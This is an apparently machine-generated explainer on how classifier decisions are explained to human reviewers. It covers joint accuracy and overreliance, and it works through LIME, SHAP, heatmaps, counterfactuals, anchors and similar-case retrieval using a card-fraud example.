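# Explaining automated classifier decisions to the people who make the final decision

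## What does a reviewer need to know about a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. It may sort card payments into fraudulent and legitimate, posts into permitted and forbidden, or scans into healthy and diseased. Banks, online platforms, hospitals and public agencies run classifiers on far more cases than their staff could check, and many leave the final decision to a person, such as a fraud analyst, content moderator, doctor or benefits officer. This person, the reviewer, sees the classifier's output and can overrule it.

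Many of the best-performing classifiers are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. The research field that tries to make them understandable is called explainable AI, but the concern is older than the name. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a substantial explanation component, and to work on neural networks in the 1990s. The field has since produced many methods but has made less progress on what a good explanation is. Martens and colleagues doubt that a general answer exists, because whether an explanation is good depends so much on who receives it, for what purpose and in what setting.

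### From features to a final decision

A classifier computes a score from features, which are single items of input such as an amount, a word or a region of an image. It flags cases that score above a threshold and passes those that score below it. The reviewer then accepts or overrules this decision.

Suppose a bank flags a card payment as fraud when a classifier scores it above 0.5. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, the classifier uses only two features: whether the payment comes from a new device (A) and whether the merchant is foreign (B).

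| New device (A) | Foreign merchant (B) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | pass |
| yes | no | 0.30 | pass |
| no | yes | 0.20 | pass |
| yes | yes | 0.80 | flag |

The payment under review was made from a new device to a foreign merchant, so it scores 0.80 and gets a flag. Neither feature alone would have been enough for a flag. A new device alone raises the score by 0.20 and a foreign merchant alone raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.70. The extra 0.40 comes from the combination of the two. The score means an 80% chance of fraud only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about four in five payments scoring 0.80 are fraudulent.

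People often describe this arrangement as a "human in the loop". Mahlow's (2026) review of research on content moderation, *Factors That Matter*, found that the definition of this phrase varies considerably between disciplines, and identified 14 factors that influence whether the person's involvement is meaningful. For a reviewer, the relevant meaning is a decision-maker with the discretion to override the classifier's recommendation, which is the sense Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) adopt in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

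### The reviewer's question

Several people may want an explanation of the same flag for different reasons. The developer wants to know whether the model is sound, for instance whether it gives too much weight to foreign merchants across a million payments. The cardholder wants to know what to do now, perhaps pay again from the old phone. The reviewer has to decide whether the flag on a single payment is right.

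*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021) similarly distinguishes developers, who debug and improve models, from decision-makers, who need to trust the system appropriately and make informed decisions, and affected people, who seek recourse or contest the outcome. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds that the decision-maker is often a buffer between the system and more vulnerable people, so the reviewer's understanding matters to them too. Research has not served these groups equally. Of the 58 works that Suresh and colleagues (2021) sorted by need in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, 21 mention debugging or improving a model and 7 mention contesting a decision.

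Martens and colleagues distinguish between why a system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. The same distinction applies to a reviewer who has to decide whether the card payment is fraudulent. The classifier flagged the payment because both features were present and 0.80 is above the 0.5 threshold. That fully explains the flag, but a reviewer can know all of it and still not know whether the payment is fraudulent.

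Suppose an explanation shows that a classifier's decision to flag a transaction depends on the cardholder's new device, and the reviewer sees in the bank's notes that the cardholder reported a broken phone yesterday. The reviewer now has a fact that the classifier lacked, and knows that it bears on what the classifier relied on. The psychologist Paul Meehl called such exceptions "broken leg" cases. They are uncommon, but catching them is much of the reason for having a reviewer.

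Reviewers also want information that isn't in any account of the model's inner workings. Liao and Varshney describe a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask, which they and their collaborators compiled by interviewing 20 designers. Besides "why this?" and "why not that?", the bank has categories on how well the system performs, what data it was trained on and how its output can properly be used.

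### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, is simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation, so it serves as its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, applied after training to a classifier that people cannot read directly. Most post-hoc methods only approximate the classifier, as Liao and Varshney point out, so they can leave out corner cases or misdescribe what it computed.

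Explanations also differ in scope. Some give an overview of how the model behaves across all cases, and others explain one decision. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor wants the overview while learning to use a new risk-assessment tool, and the tool's reasoning about a particular patient once treatment begins. A small decision tree can provide both, because the full tree is the overview and the path that one case takes through it explains that case.

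The card-payment classifier is an interpretable model, fully described by the four rows of the table. At a threshold of 0.5, those rows reduce to the rule "flag when both features are present". With 30 yes-or-no features, the table would have more than a billion rows, too many to read, so a reviewer who wanted to understand the decision on one payment would need either a simpler model or a post-hoc explanation.

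### Joint accuracy

Whatever reviewers know, it shows in how they treat the classifier's right outputs and its wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measure the two separately. The agreement rate, *a*, is how often reviewers accept the classifier's output when it is right. The recovery rate, *r*, is how often they reach the right answer when it is wrong. If *p* is the classifier's accuracy, the accuracy of classifier and reviewer together is

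joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The first term is the share of cases where the classifier was right and the reviewer kept its decision, and the second is the share where the classifier was wrong and the reviewer corrected it. *p* must be the classifier's accuracy on the cases that reach the reviewer. For a fraud analyst who sees only flagged payments, *p* should be the share of flags that are correct, which can be very different from the classifier's accuracy over all payments.

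Suppose a classifier is right in 90% of cases (p = 0.9), and a reviewer accepts 95% of its correct decisions (a = 0.95) and corrects 30% of its errors (r = 0.3). In 1,000 cases, the classifier gets 900 right. The reviewer accepts 855 of these and wrongly overrules 45, but corrects only 30 of the classifier's 100 errors. Together they get 855 + 30 = 885 right, a joint accuracy of 0.885, so the bank would have made fewer errors using the classifier alone.

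The 70 uncorrected errors are cases of overreliance, which means accepting the classifier's output when it is wrong. With only two labels, the overreliance rate is 1 − r, here 0.7. With more labels, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer but choose another wrong one, so some failures to recover are not overreliance.

For the pair to beat the classifier alone, p·a + (1 − p)·r must exceed p. Subtracting p·a from both sides gives

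(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

On this measure, a reviewer is worth having only if they correct more errors than they introduce. In the example, the reviewer corrects errors in 3% of cases and introduces them in 4.5%. With a still at 0.95, the reviewer would have to correct more than 45% of the classifier's errors to be worth having.

The condition is harder to meet as classifiers improve. At p = 0.99 there are 99 correct outputs for every error, so a reviewer who wrongly overrules 5% of the correct ones lowers accuracy even if they catch every error. Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit on overrides in total. If the share of outputs a reviewer overrules is more than twice the classifier's error rate, the reviewer and classifier together must be less accurate than the classifier alone. Overruling at random lowers the accuracy of any classifier that is right more than half the time.

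In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove an equivalent inequality. It is one half of a stricter test, which also requires the pair to beat the human working alone. Only three of the seven clinical studies they analysed passed this test. Their counts are enough to calculate *a* and *r* for each study. Two of these studies appear below, along with the worked example and one group from Cohen and colleagues. Students in that group answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with only the classifier's answer to help them.

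| Setting | p | a | r | r needed to match the classifier | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments (worked example) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.885 |
| Knee MRI scans (Campagner and colleagues) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Spinal X-rays (Campagner and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| LSAT questions (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.56 | 0.485 |

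The radiologists reading MRIs corrected 203 of the simulated classifier's 306 errors but were still less accurate than the classifier, because they also rejected 249 of its 1,242 correct outputs. In 238 of those 249 cases, they had started with a wrong diagnosis and kept it. The orthopaedists reading X-rays corrected 55 of 64 errors and rejected only 25 of 224 correct outputs.

Neither a single accuracy figure nor a count of how often reviewers follow the classifier shows whether they follow it in the right cases. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a reviewer who accepts 7 of its 10 outputs. Depending on which seven the reviewer accepts, 10, 8, 6 or 4 of the final decisions could be correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally separates the probability that a person follows the recommendation from the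 person's ability to tell cases apart.

Even *a* and *r* don't show whether the classifier changed a reviewer's decision. A reviewer who accepts a flag, correct or wrong, might have made the same decision without it. Researchers commonly test for this by having people answer once before they see the classifier's output and once after. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of 22 studies. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real reviewers never make that first, independent decision, and that people who do make one may cling to it. A comparison group of unassisted reviewers avoids the problem. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, counts overreliance only where assisted reviewers followed a wrong recommendation on an item that unassisted reviewers got right. By that count, overreliance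 affected few cases per legal requirement, and the assisted reviewers caught most of the system's mistakes.

### Why ratings are a poor substitute

It is much easier to ask reviewers whether they trust a system, feel satisfied with it or understand it, because nobody has to establish the right answers first. But trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, and a reviewer's job is to treat some of its outputs differently from others. If trust rises, reviewers accept more of everything, so *a* goes up and *r* goes down. In the worked example, a reviewer who came to trust the classifier completely would raise joint accuracy from 0.885 to 0.9 but catch no errors. Trust is also only loosely linked to behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues note that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow a recommendation.

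*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of explaining a classifier's answers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated classifier, right three times in four, gave its own answer along with either four similar plates of known fat content or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. All 65 participants in this part of the experiment saw both kinds of explanation.

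When the classifier was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. Yet they trusted the ingredient lists more (3.68 against 3.44 out of 5), and 63% preferred them. Participants' sense of understanding did not differ between the two. Overall accuracy would not have revealed the gap either, because the agreement rates slightly favored the ingredient lists (81% against 78%) and the totals were almost equal. These were online workers with little at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to a fraud desk, but Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiment.

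They also tested a popular shortcut, in which participants predict what the classifier will decide instead of making the decision themselves. The preference reversed in this task, with most people favouring the similar plates. Predicting the classifier's decision forces people to study the explanation, whereas a reviewer making their own decision can skip it.

Confidence is misleading in a similar way. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students visual puzzles, then showed them the classifier's answer, followed by an explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but the students' confidence hardly changed. Adding the explanation raised mean confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy was about the same, at 48.8%. The sample is small, but anyone who looked only at confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation improved performance. Ratings can still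 indicate whether staff will tolerate a system, and they sometimes match performance, but checking whether they do requires measuring performance as well.

### What participants must know

Researchers can fairly blame reviewers for a bad decision only if the reviewers had the means to find a better one. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) formally requires that an ideally rational person, given only what the participants received, be able to work out the best choice. Participants therefore need a clear statement of the options and the possible states of the world, a scoring rule that assigns a value to each outcome, and enough information to judge how probable each state is. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI assistance, only 10 met this standard in even one experimental condition.

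Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants see a flight's details, a prediction of whether it will be delayed and a figure for the model's confidence. They are told that the model is 80% accurate and that each mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are delayed or exactly what the confidence figure measures. If the group with explanations follows more wrong predictions, Hullman and colleagues argue that this does not establish a bias such as overreliance, because even a perfectly rational person could not have worked out the right choice from that information.

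Scoring matters as much as probability. Under another rule they consider, booking earns 0.5 if the flight is on time and loses 1 if it is late, while declining loses 0.5 if the flight is on time and earns 0.8 if it is late. With *q* for the chance of a delay, booking is the better choice only when

0.5(1 − q) − q > −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q

which works out to q < 0.36, roughly. Someone who puts the chance of delay at 40% should decline, even though the flight will probably leave on time. If it does, the decision was still the right one, and a researcher who marks it as an error has mistaken bad luck for bad judgement.

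The same reasoning limits what we can expect of the reviewer at the bank. Suppose the 0.80 score is calibrated, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the reviewer knows nothing about the payment beyond the two features. The reviewer's best policy is then to uphold every such flag. One in five will be wrong, and the recovery rate on those will be zero, through no fault of the reviewer. An explanation that names the new device and the foreign merchant would not change this, because the reviewer can already see both. A phone call or a note that the cardholder is travelling might change it.

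## How can one decision be explained after the classifier has been trained?

Most post-hoc methods do little more than change a case, score it again and compare the two scores. This works even when nobody can read the classifier, because it only requires being able to run it. The methods differ in which changes they try and in whether they turn the new scores into a number for each feature, a coloured image, an altered case or a rule. The card payment from a new device to a foreign merchant, which scored 0.80 against a threshold of 0.5, is simple enough to work through by hand with almost all of them.

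### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to a complicated classifier in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. It has four steps:

1. Break the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
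2. Make thousands of copies with random parts missing, and run the classifier on each.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's scores from a handful of the parts.

The fit minimises the weighted error

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

where f(z) is the classifier's score for copy z, g(z) is the linear model's estimate and π(z) is the copy's weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a diagnosis of flu and "no fatigue" counted against it. The list answers the question of which parts push the score up or down in cases much like this one. It is a surrogate for one neighbourhood only, unlike a surrogate tree, which imitates the classifier on all cases.

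The card payment has only four possible copies. Suppose LIME draws them equally often and halves the weight for each feature removed, so that the payment itself counts 1, the copies with one feature missing count 0.5 and the copy with neither counts 0.25. The best-fitting linear model is then

score ≈ −0.08 + 0.47·A + 0.37·B

The analyst sees coefficients of 0.47 for the new device and 0.37 for the foreign merchant. For the payment itself, the formula gives 0.76 instead of 0.80, because a sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce a score that jumps when two features occur together. The coefficients also depend on what counts as close. Even though the classifier stays the same, they fall to 0.40 and 0.30 when all four copies have equal weight, and rise towards 0.60 and 0.50 as distant copies lose influence.

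In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. After seeing ten of its decisions, 10 of the 27 participants trusted it. After seeing the same ten photographs with LIME's highlighted patches, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. However, the participants were judging the whole classifier rather than a single decision, and its flaw is easy to recognise once highlighted.

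### Shapley values and SHAP

The trouble with the card payment is that 0.40 of its score belongs to neither feature alone. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem for games in which several players earn a payoff together. His solution has the players join one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to classifiers under the name SHAP, with features as the players and the score as the payoff. The attribution for feature *i* is

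φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The value v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Two features can join in two orders, so each order counts one half. The baseline is a payment with neither feature, which scores 0.10.

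| Order | Added by new device (A) | Added by foreign merchant (B) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| B, then A | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | **0.40** | **0.30** |

The attributions sum to 0.70, the difference between the payment's score (0.80) and the baseline (0.10). An analyst would typically see them as a series of bars that starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.80.

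The bars show Shapley values, which divide the difference between this score and the baseline among the features. They don't show what the score would be without a feature. If the device turned out not to be new, the classifier would give 0.20, not the 0.40 an analyst might expect after subtracting the device's attribution of 0.40. Without the merchant feature, the score would be 0.30, although subtracting its attribution of 0.30 gives 0.50, right on the threshold. Removing either feature lowers the score by more than its attribution (0.60 against 0.40 for the device, and 0.50 against 0.30 for the merchant) because it also removes all of the extra 0.40 that the two produce together, which the Shapley calculation splits equally between them.

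The answer also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a payment from a known device to a foreign merchant, which scores 0.20, the new device accounts for the entire 0.60 difference and the foreign merchant for none of it. Lundberg and Lee use the average score over many cases as the baseline, so their version explains why this payment scores higher than payments in general.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind with three properties:

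- The attributions add up to the score, counting from the base value.
- A feature that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

LIME's usual weights violate the first or the third property. The proof takes v(S) as given, but software can score a payment with an "absent" feature in more than one way. It can fill the gap with values from random payments, or only with values that tend to accompany the known features. Random filling ignores, for example, that a foreign merchant usually goes with a foreign currency. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two choices give the same results only when the features are independent, so two programs can both compute Shapley values correctly and get different results.

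Computing Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of features, which is impractical with 30 features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose approximation, samples subsets and fits the same kind of regression as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. When the classifier is a collection of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the trees' structure to avoid scoring every subset.

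### Heatmaps for images and text

An image has thousands of pixels as features, so a list of numbers for them would be unusable. Instead, software colours the image, or shades the words of a text, to show the reviewer where the classifier's evidence seems to lie. Heatmaps that look similar can come from quite different calculations.

Occlusion is the simpler of the two main approaches. It covers one patch of the image, or deletes one word, runs the classifier again and colours that part by how far the score falls. A variant called RISE covers many random patches at once and averages the results. For the card payment, the drops are 0.60 and 0.50, which add up to more than the 0.70 to be explained, so the colours of an occlusion map can't be read as shares of the total. The drops can also add up to too little when evidence is duplicated. If a scan has two lesions and either would be enough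 for the same score, covering one changes nothing, and both stay uncoloured.

Gradient methods need access to the inside of a neural network. They calculate how fast the score would change with a tiny change in each pixel, for all pixels in a single backward pass through the network. Suppose the payment classifier computed its score from the formula

score = 0.10 + 0.20a + 0.10b + 0.40ab

where *a* and *b* can take any value from 0 to 1. This reproduces all four rows of the original table. At the flagged payment (a = b = 1) the gradient is 0.60 for the device and 0.50 for the merchant, the same as with occlusion. Integrated Gradients, another popular method, instead averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the case and multiplies it by the change in each feature. Along that line the device's gradient rises from 0.20 to 0.60, with an average of 0.40, and the merchant's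 rises from 0.10 to 0.50, with an average of 0.30. For this formula those are the Shapley values again.

Grad-CAM, which is widely used for images, takes its gradients at a late layer of the network. Each position in that layer summarises a whole region of the image, so the reviewer sees blurry patches instead of scattered pixels.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, tested attribution methods on images where they knew roughly what the right answer should be. They pasted shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds and trained two kinds of image network. In a convolutional network, the older type, three gradient-based methods placed about 95% of the attribution on the pasted object when the background carried no information about the label. That share fell to about 50% when the background helped to predict the label, so the heatmaps revealed the shortcut. In a vision transformer,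 a newer type, the share was only about 70% even with uninformative backgrounds. A heatmap that extends beyond the object is therefore weaker evidence of a shortcut in a vision transformer.

The results for text were less even. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed reply whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of the attribution each method assigned to that word. Deleting words one at a time assigned it 100%, an approximation of Shapley values 67%, LIME 37%, Kernel SHAP 14% and Integrated Gradients 4%. The test suits deletion especially well because a single word determines the reply. Lee and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients did badly because its straight line passes through points between words that correspond to no text, just as a payment cannot be half from a new device. On a second version of the model, which followed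 the trigger less reliably, the ranking was the same but every method assigned less than 8% to the trigger.

### How the attribution methods compare

No ranking of explanation methods has stayed the same across tasks. In Lee and colleagues' tests on tabular data, Integrated Gradients had no error on a hand-built network with interacting features, while Kernel SHAP did worst. When some features cancelled others out, sampled Shapley values did best, and the error of Integrated Gradients was about three times as large.

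*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) compares four established explanation methods with a new one, also called AGOP-IxG, on three artificial tasks. Each task has 20 features, most of them irrelevant. The new method multiplies gradients by feature values after filtering out directions in which the score rarely varies. The figures below are correlations between each method's ranking of the features and the true ranking, where 1 is perfect.

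| Method | Linear task | Nonlinear task | Interacting features | Seconds per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.02–0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 33 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 15 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

AGOP-IxG led on most measures, but LIME was better at identifying the most important features in the linear task, and SHAP was slightly better at this in the nonlinear task. LIME did very poorly when features interacted, as the card payment example would suggest, because it fits straight lines. With interactions, even AGOP-IxG gave 40% of its attribution to features that did not affect the true answer, and SHAP gave 50%.

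Some of that 40% may be real. Katakam took the correct attributions from the formula that generated the data, but the network had fitted its noisy training labels perfectly and may have learned to use irrelevant features. A bigger limitation for reviewers is that the benchmark left out every case the network got wrong. It also tested only one type of network.

Katakam compared five methods on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit-card defaults, by neutralising the features that each method ranked highest overall, retraining the network and measuring the loss of accuracy. The methods performed similarly. Integrated Gradients ranked first and AGOP-IxG last on the income data, while LIME ranked first on the credit data.

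Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the classifier only if both depend on the same choices, such as the baseline and how features are removed. The new device has received attributions of 0.40, 0.47 and 0.60 so far, and each is the correct answer to a different question. A bank that shows its analysts an attribution therefore has to tell them which question it answers.

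### Counterfactual explanations

Attributions divide up a score, but the analyst has to uphold or lift a flag. A counterfactual explanation is about the flag itself, since it describes a small change to the input that would have put the case on the other side of the threshold. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed finding this change by a search that holds the classifier fixed and varies the case:

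minimise λ · [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The original case is *x*, the altered case is *x′* and the desired score is *y′*. The first term penalises the difference between the altered case's score and *y′*, and the second penalises the distance between *x′* and *x*. The search raises λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to *y′*. Starting the search from different random points can produce different counterfactuals.

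For the card payment there are two:

- From a known device, the payment would have scored 0.20 and passed.
- To a domestic merchant, the payment would have scored 0.30 and passed.

Each counterfactual changes one feature, so the two are equally near the original case unless the bank gives one kind of change more weight. An analyst who sees both knows that the flag depends on two facts and would be removed if either were wrong. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.25, only the change to a known device would still remove the flag, because the other change gives a score of 0.30. The Shapley values would be the same at any threshold.

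The main difficulty is defining "near". Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's typical spread in the data and add up the results, a measure that also favours changing few features. They compared it with a plain squared distance on a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their college grades, LSAT scores and race, searching for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. With the squared distance, the search assigned students a race of −0.3, although only 0 and 1 had a meaning. Once race was restricted to those two values, it proposed college grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, it left college grades unchanged and produced sentences such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

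For both black students in the example, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on race. If their race had stayed the same, that would not have proved the predictions were independent of race, because a counterfactual shows only one of the ways a decision could have been different.

Later methods differ mainly in how they define closeness, according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). Some change as few features as possible, and others allow many changes if the total distance is small. Yes-or-no features need separate treatment because their spread can be zero on Wachter and colleagues' measure, and the method cannot divide by zero. This happens, for example, when fewer than half of all payments come from new devices. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods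 on 18 datasets, combines ordinary distance for numbers with a count of changed categories.

Furman and colleagues score each method on whether the decision changes, how far the new case is from the original, how many features change and how plausible the new case is. These aims conflict, because the nearest case with a different decision may be one that never occurs, such as a brand-new account with years of payment history, and reaching a realistic case takes a larger change. Photographs are an extreme example, because the smallest change that alters the label is often invisible to people. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count among the method's attractions that it needs little computing, but they call the assumption that similarity can sensibly be defined "contentious".

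Much of this research is aimed at rejected applicants, who need to know what they can change. Reviewers need facts they can check. An applicant can't act on being told that the decision would have been different if they were five years older, but the same explanation gives a benefits officer a good reason to check the date of birth on file.

### Anchors

An anchor is a set of conditions that keeps the decision the same almost regardless of what else about the case changes, which makes it close to the reverse of a counterfactual. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define it as a rule that the case satisfies and that has high precision. A rule's precision is the share of altered copies satisfying it that get the same decision as the original case, and the required level might be 95%. Its coverage is the share of all copies to which it applies. The method searches for the rule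 with the widest coverage among those that are precise enough.

The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It samples the most promising candidates until it can tell them apart with confidence, and keeps the best few at each stage. If the copies of the card payment fall evenly on its four possible combinations, the candidates look like this:

| Rule | Precision (share flagged) | Coverage |
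|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 25% | 100% |
| new device | 50% | 50% |
| foreign merchant | 50% | 50% |
| new device and foreign merchant | 100% | 25% |

Only the last row qualifies, so the anchor is "new device and foreign merchant". With two features, this anchor just restates the payment. If the classifier had 30 features and the same anchor held, the analyst would know that the other 28 could change with little chance of removing the flag. A payment that passes can have a shorter anchor, since "known device" alone guarantees a pass.

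Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students to predict a classifier's decisions on new cases, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. On an income-prediction task, students who had seen one anchor were right every time they answered, compared with 68% of the time for students who had seen one LIME explanation. With the anchor, students answered in 43% of cases, against 89% with LIME, and took half as long. The difference in precision disappeared after two explanations. On a second task, about reoffending, precision was the same after one explanation but much higher with anchors after two. Anchors do seem to make it clearer where an explanation applies. But these results may not carry over to a reviewer's own decisions, because the students were only predicting the classifier's, a shortcut that reversed people's preferences in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals.

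Anchors are least helpful for borderline cases. The income classifier placed one person above its cut-off with a probability of only 57%, and the anchor for that decision needed nine conditions, including country, age band, occupation and marital status. This told the reader little except that the decision was close. The Alan Turing Institute also notes that the method has to cut continuous features, such as amounts, into bands, which can create arbitrary thresholds. If an anchor includes "amount over £500", the £500 may come from the explanation software and not from the classifier.

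### Similar past cases

The remaining approach shows earlier cases that resemble the current one, ideally with their outcomes, rather than weights or rules. The plates of known fat content in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment were explanations of this kind. Suppose the bank's system retrieves five past payments from new devices to foreign merchants, and investigators had found fraud in four of them. The analyst learns what happened in similar cases, which no attribution shows.

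Some classifiers make decisions by retrieving similar earlier cases. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a medical classifier that finds the most similar earlier patients and averages their outcomes, so those patients are the actual grounds for its decision. With any other classifier, retrieval is a separate step, and the cases it finds may have played no special part in the score. One remedy, when the classifier is a neural network, is to measure similarity by comparing the values it computes for each case just before its decision.

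The similarity measure determines which payments the reviewer sees. If the bank's system also matched payments on the cardholder's recent flight bookings, the five nearest payments might all be from travellers with new phones, and perhaps only one would be fraudulent. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbours of misclassified cases to check whether the features and the distance measure suit the task.

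Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, compared two ways of choosing training images to explain a network's decision. They showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script meant to be unfamiliar to them, and asked them to judge whether the network had classified each digit correctly. One group also saw the three training images that the network treated as most similar to the digit. The other group saw images that were less similar to the digit but more typical of the class the network had chosen.

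Typical examples made errors easier to notice than the nearest images did. Participants who saw typical examples rated the network's wrong answers 2.49 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.83 among those who saw the nearest images. Ratings of its right answers hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). This is probably because a misread digit tends to resemble odd examples of the wrong class, so the nearest images make the mistake look reasonable.

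Both groups saw examples only from the class that the network had predicted. A fraud analyst shown examples this way would see confirmed frauds that look like the current payment but no legitimate payments that look like it, so a fair selection has to include both.

### Methods, questions and costs

The amount of computing a method needs depends mostly on how many times it runs the classifier. A 2026 comparison, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used 5,000 altered copies for each LIME explanation and 50 steps for Integrated Gradients. In the original anchors paper, each anchor took between a few seconds and a few minutes. A bank can do that much computing for the payments its analysts review, but not for every payment it processes. A language model can turn any of these outputs into a written rationale, but running it takes additional computing.

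| Method | What the reviewer sees | Question answered | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Short list of weighted features | What pushes the score up or down near this case? | Medium: often thousands of runs |
| SHAP | Bars from a baseline to the score | How does each feature share in the difference from the baseline? | Low for tree models, high for others; exact calculation doubles with each feature |
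| Occlusion | Coloured image or shaded text | How far does the score fall without this part? | Medium: one run per patch or word |
| Gradient heatmap | Coloured image or shaded text | Where would a tiny change move the score most? | Very low: one pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Coloured image, shaded text or bars | How does each feature share in the difference from the baseline? | Low: about 50 passes |
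| Counterfactual | Altered case with the other decision | What small change would reverse the decision? | Usually low: one search |
| Anchor | Short if-then rule | Which conditions are enough to keep the decision? | High: repeated sampling |
| Similar past cases | Earlier cases, ideally with outcomes | What happened in cases like this one? | Low to medium: depends on the archive and the distance measure |

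## How far do these explanations describe what the classifier did?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the classifier's output, whether or not that output was right. For the flagged card payment, an explanation that names the new device and the foreign merchant is faithful even if the payment was legitimate. If the software had instead cited the size of the payment, which is not one of this classifier's inputs, the explanation would be unfaithful even if the payment was fraudulent. An analyst might still believe it, because large payments are a common worry.

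Anyone with the classifier's four-row table could catch that mistake. Researchers use less direct checks when a classifier is too large for such a table.

### Dependence on the baseline

An attribution explains the difference between a case's score and a baseline score, so even a correctly computed one can mislead a reviewer who doesn't know what the baseline is. The earlier calculation for the card payment used a domestic payment from a known device as the baseline. Suppose the bank instead uses a domestic payment from a new device, which scores 0.30. Both payments now come from a new device, so the device gets 0 and the merchant gets the whole difference of 0.50.

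| Baseline | Baseline score | New device (A) | Foreign merchant (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known device, domestic merchant | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| New device, domestic merchant | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

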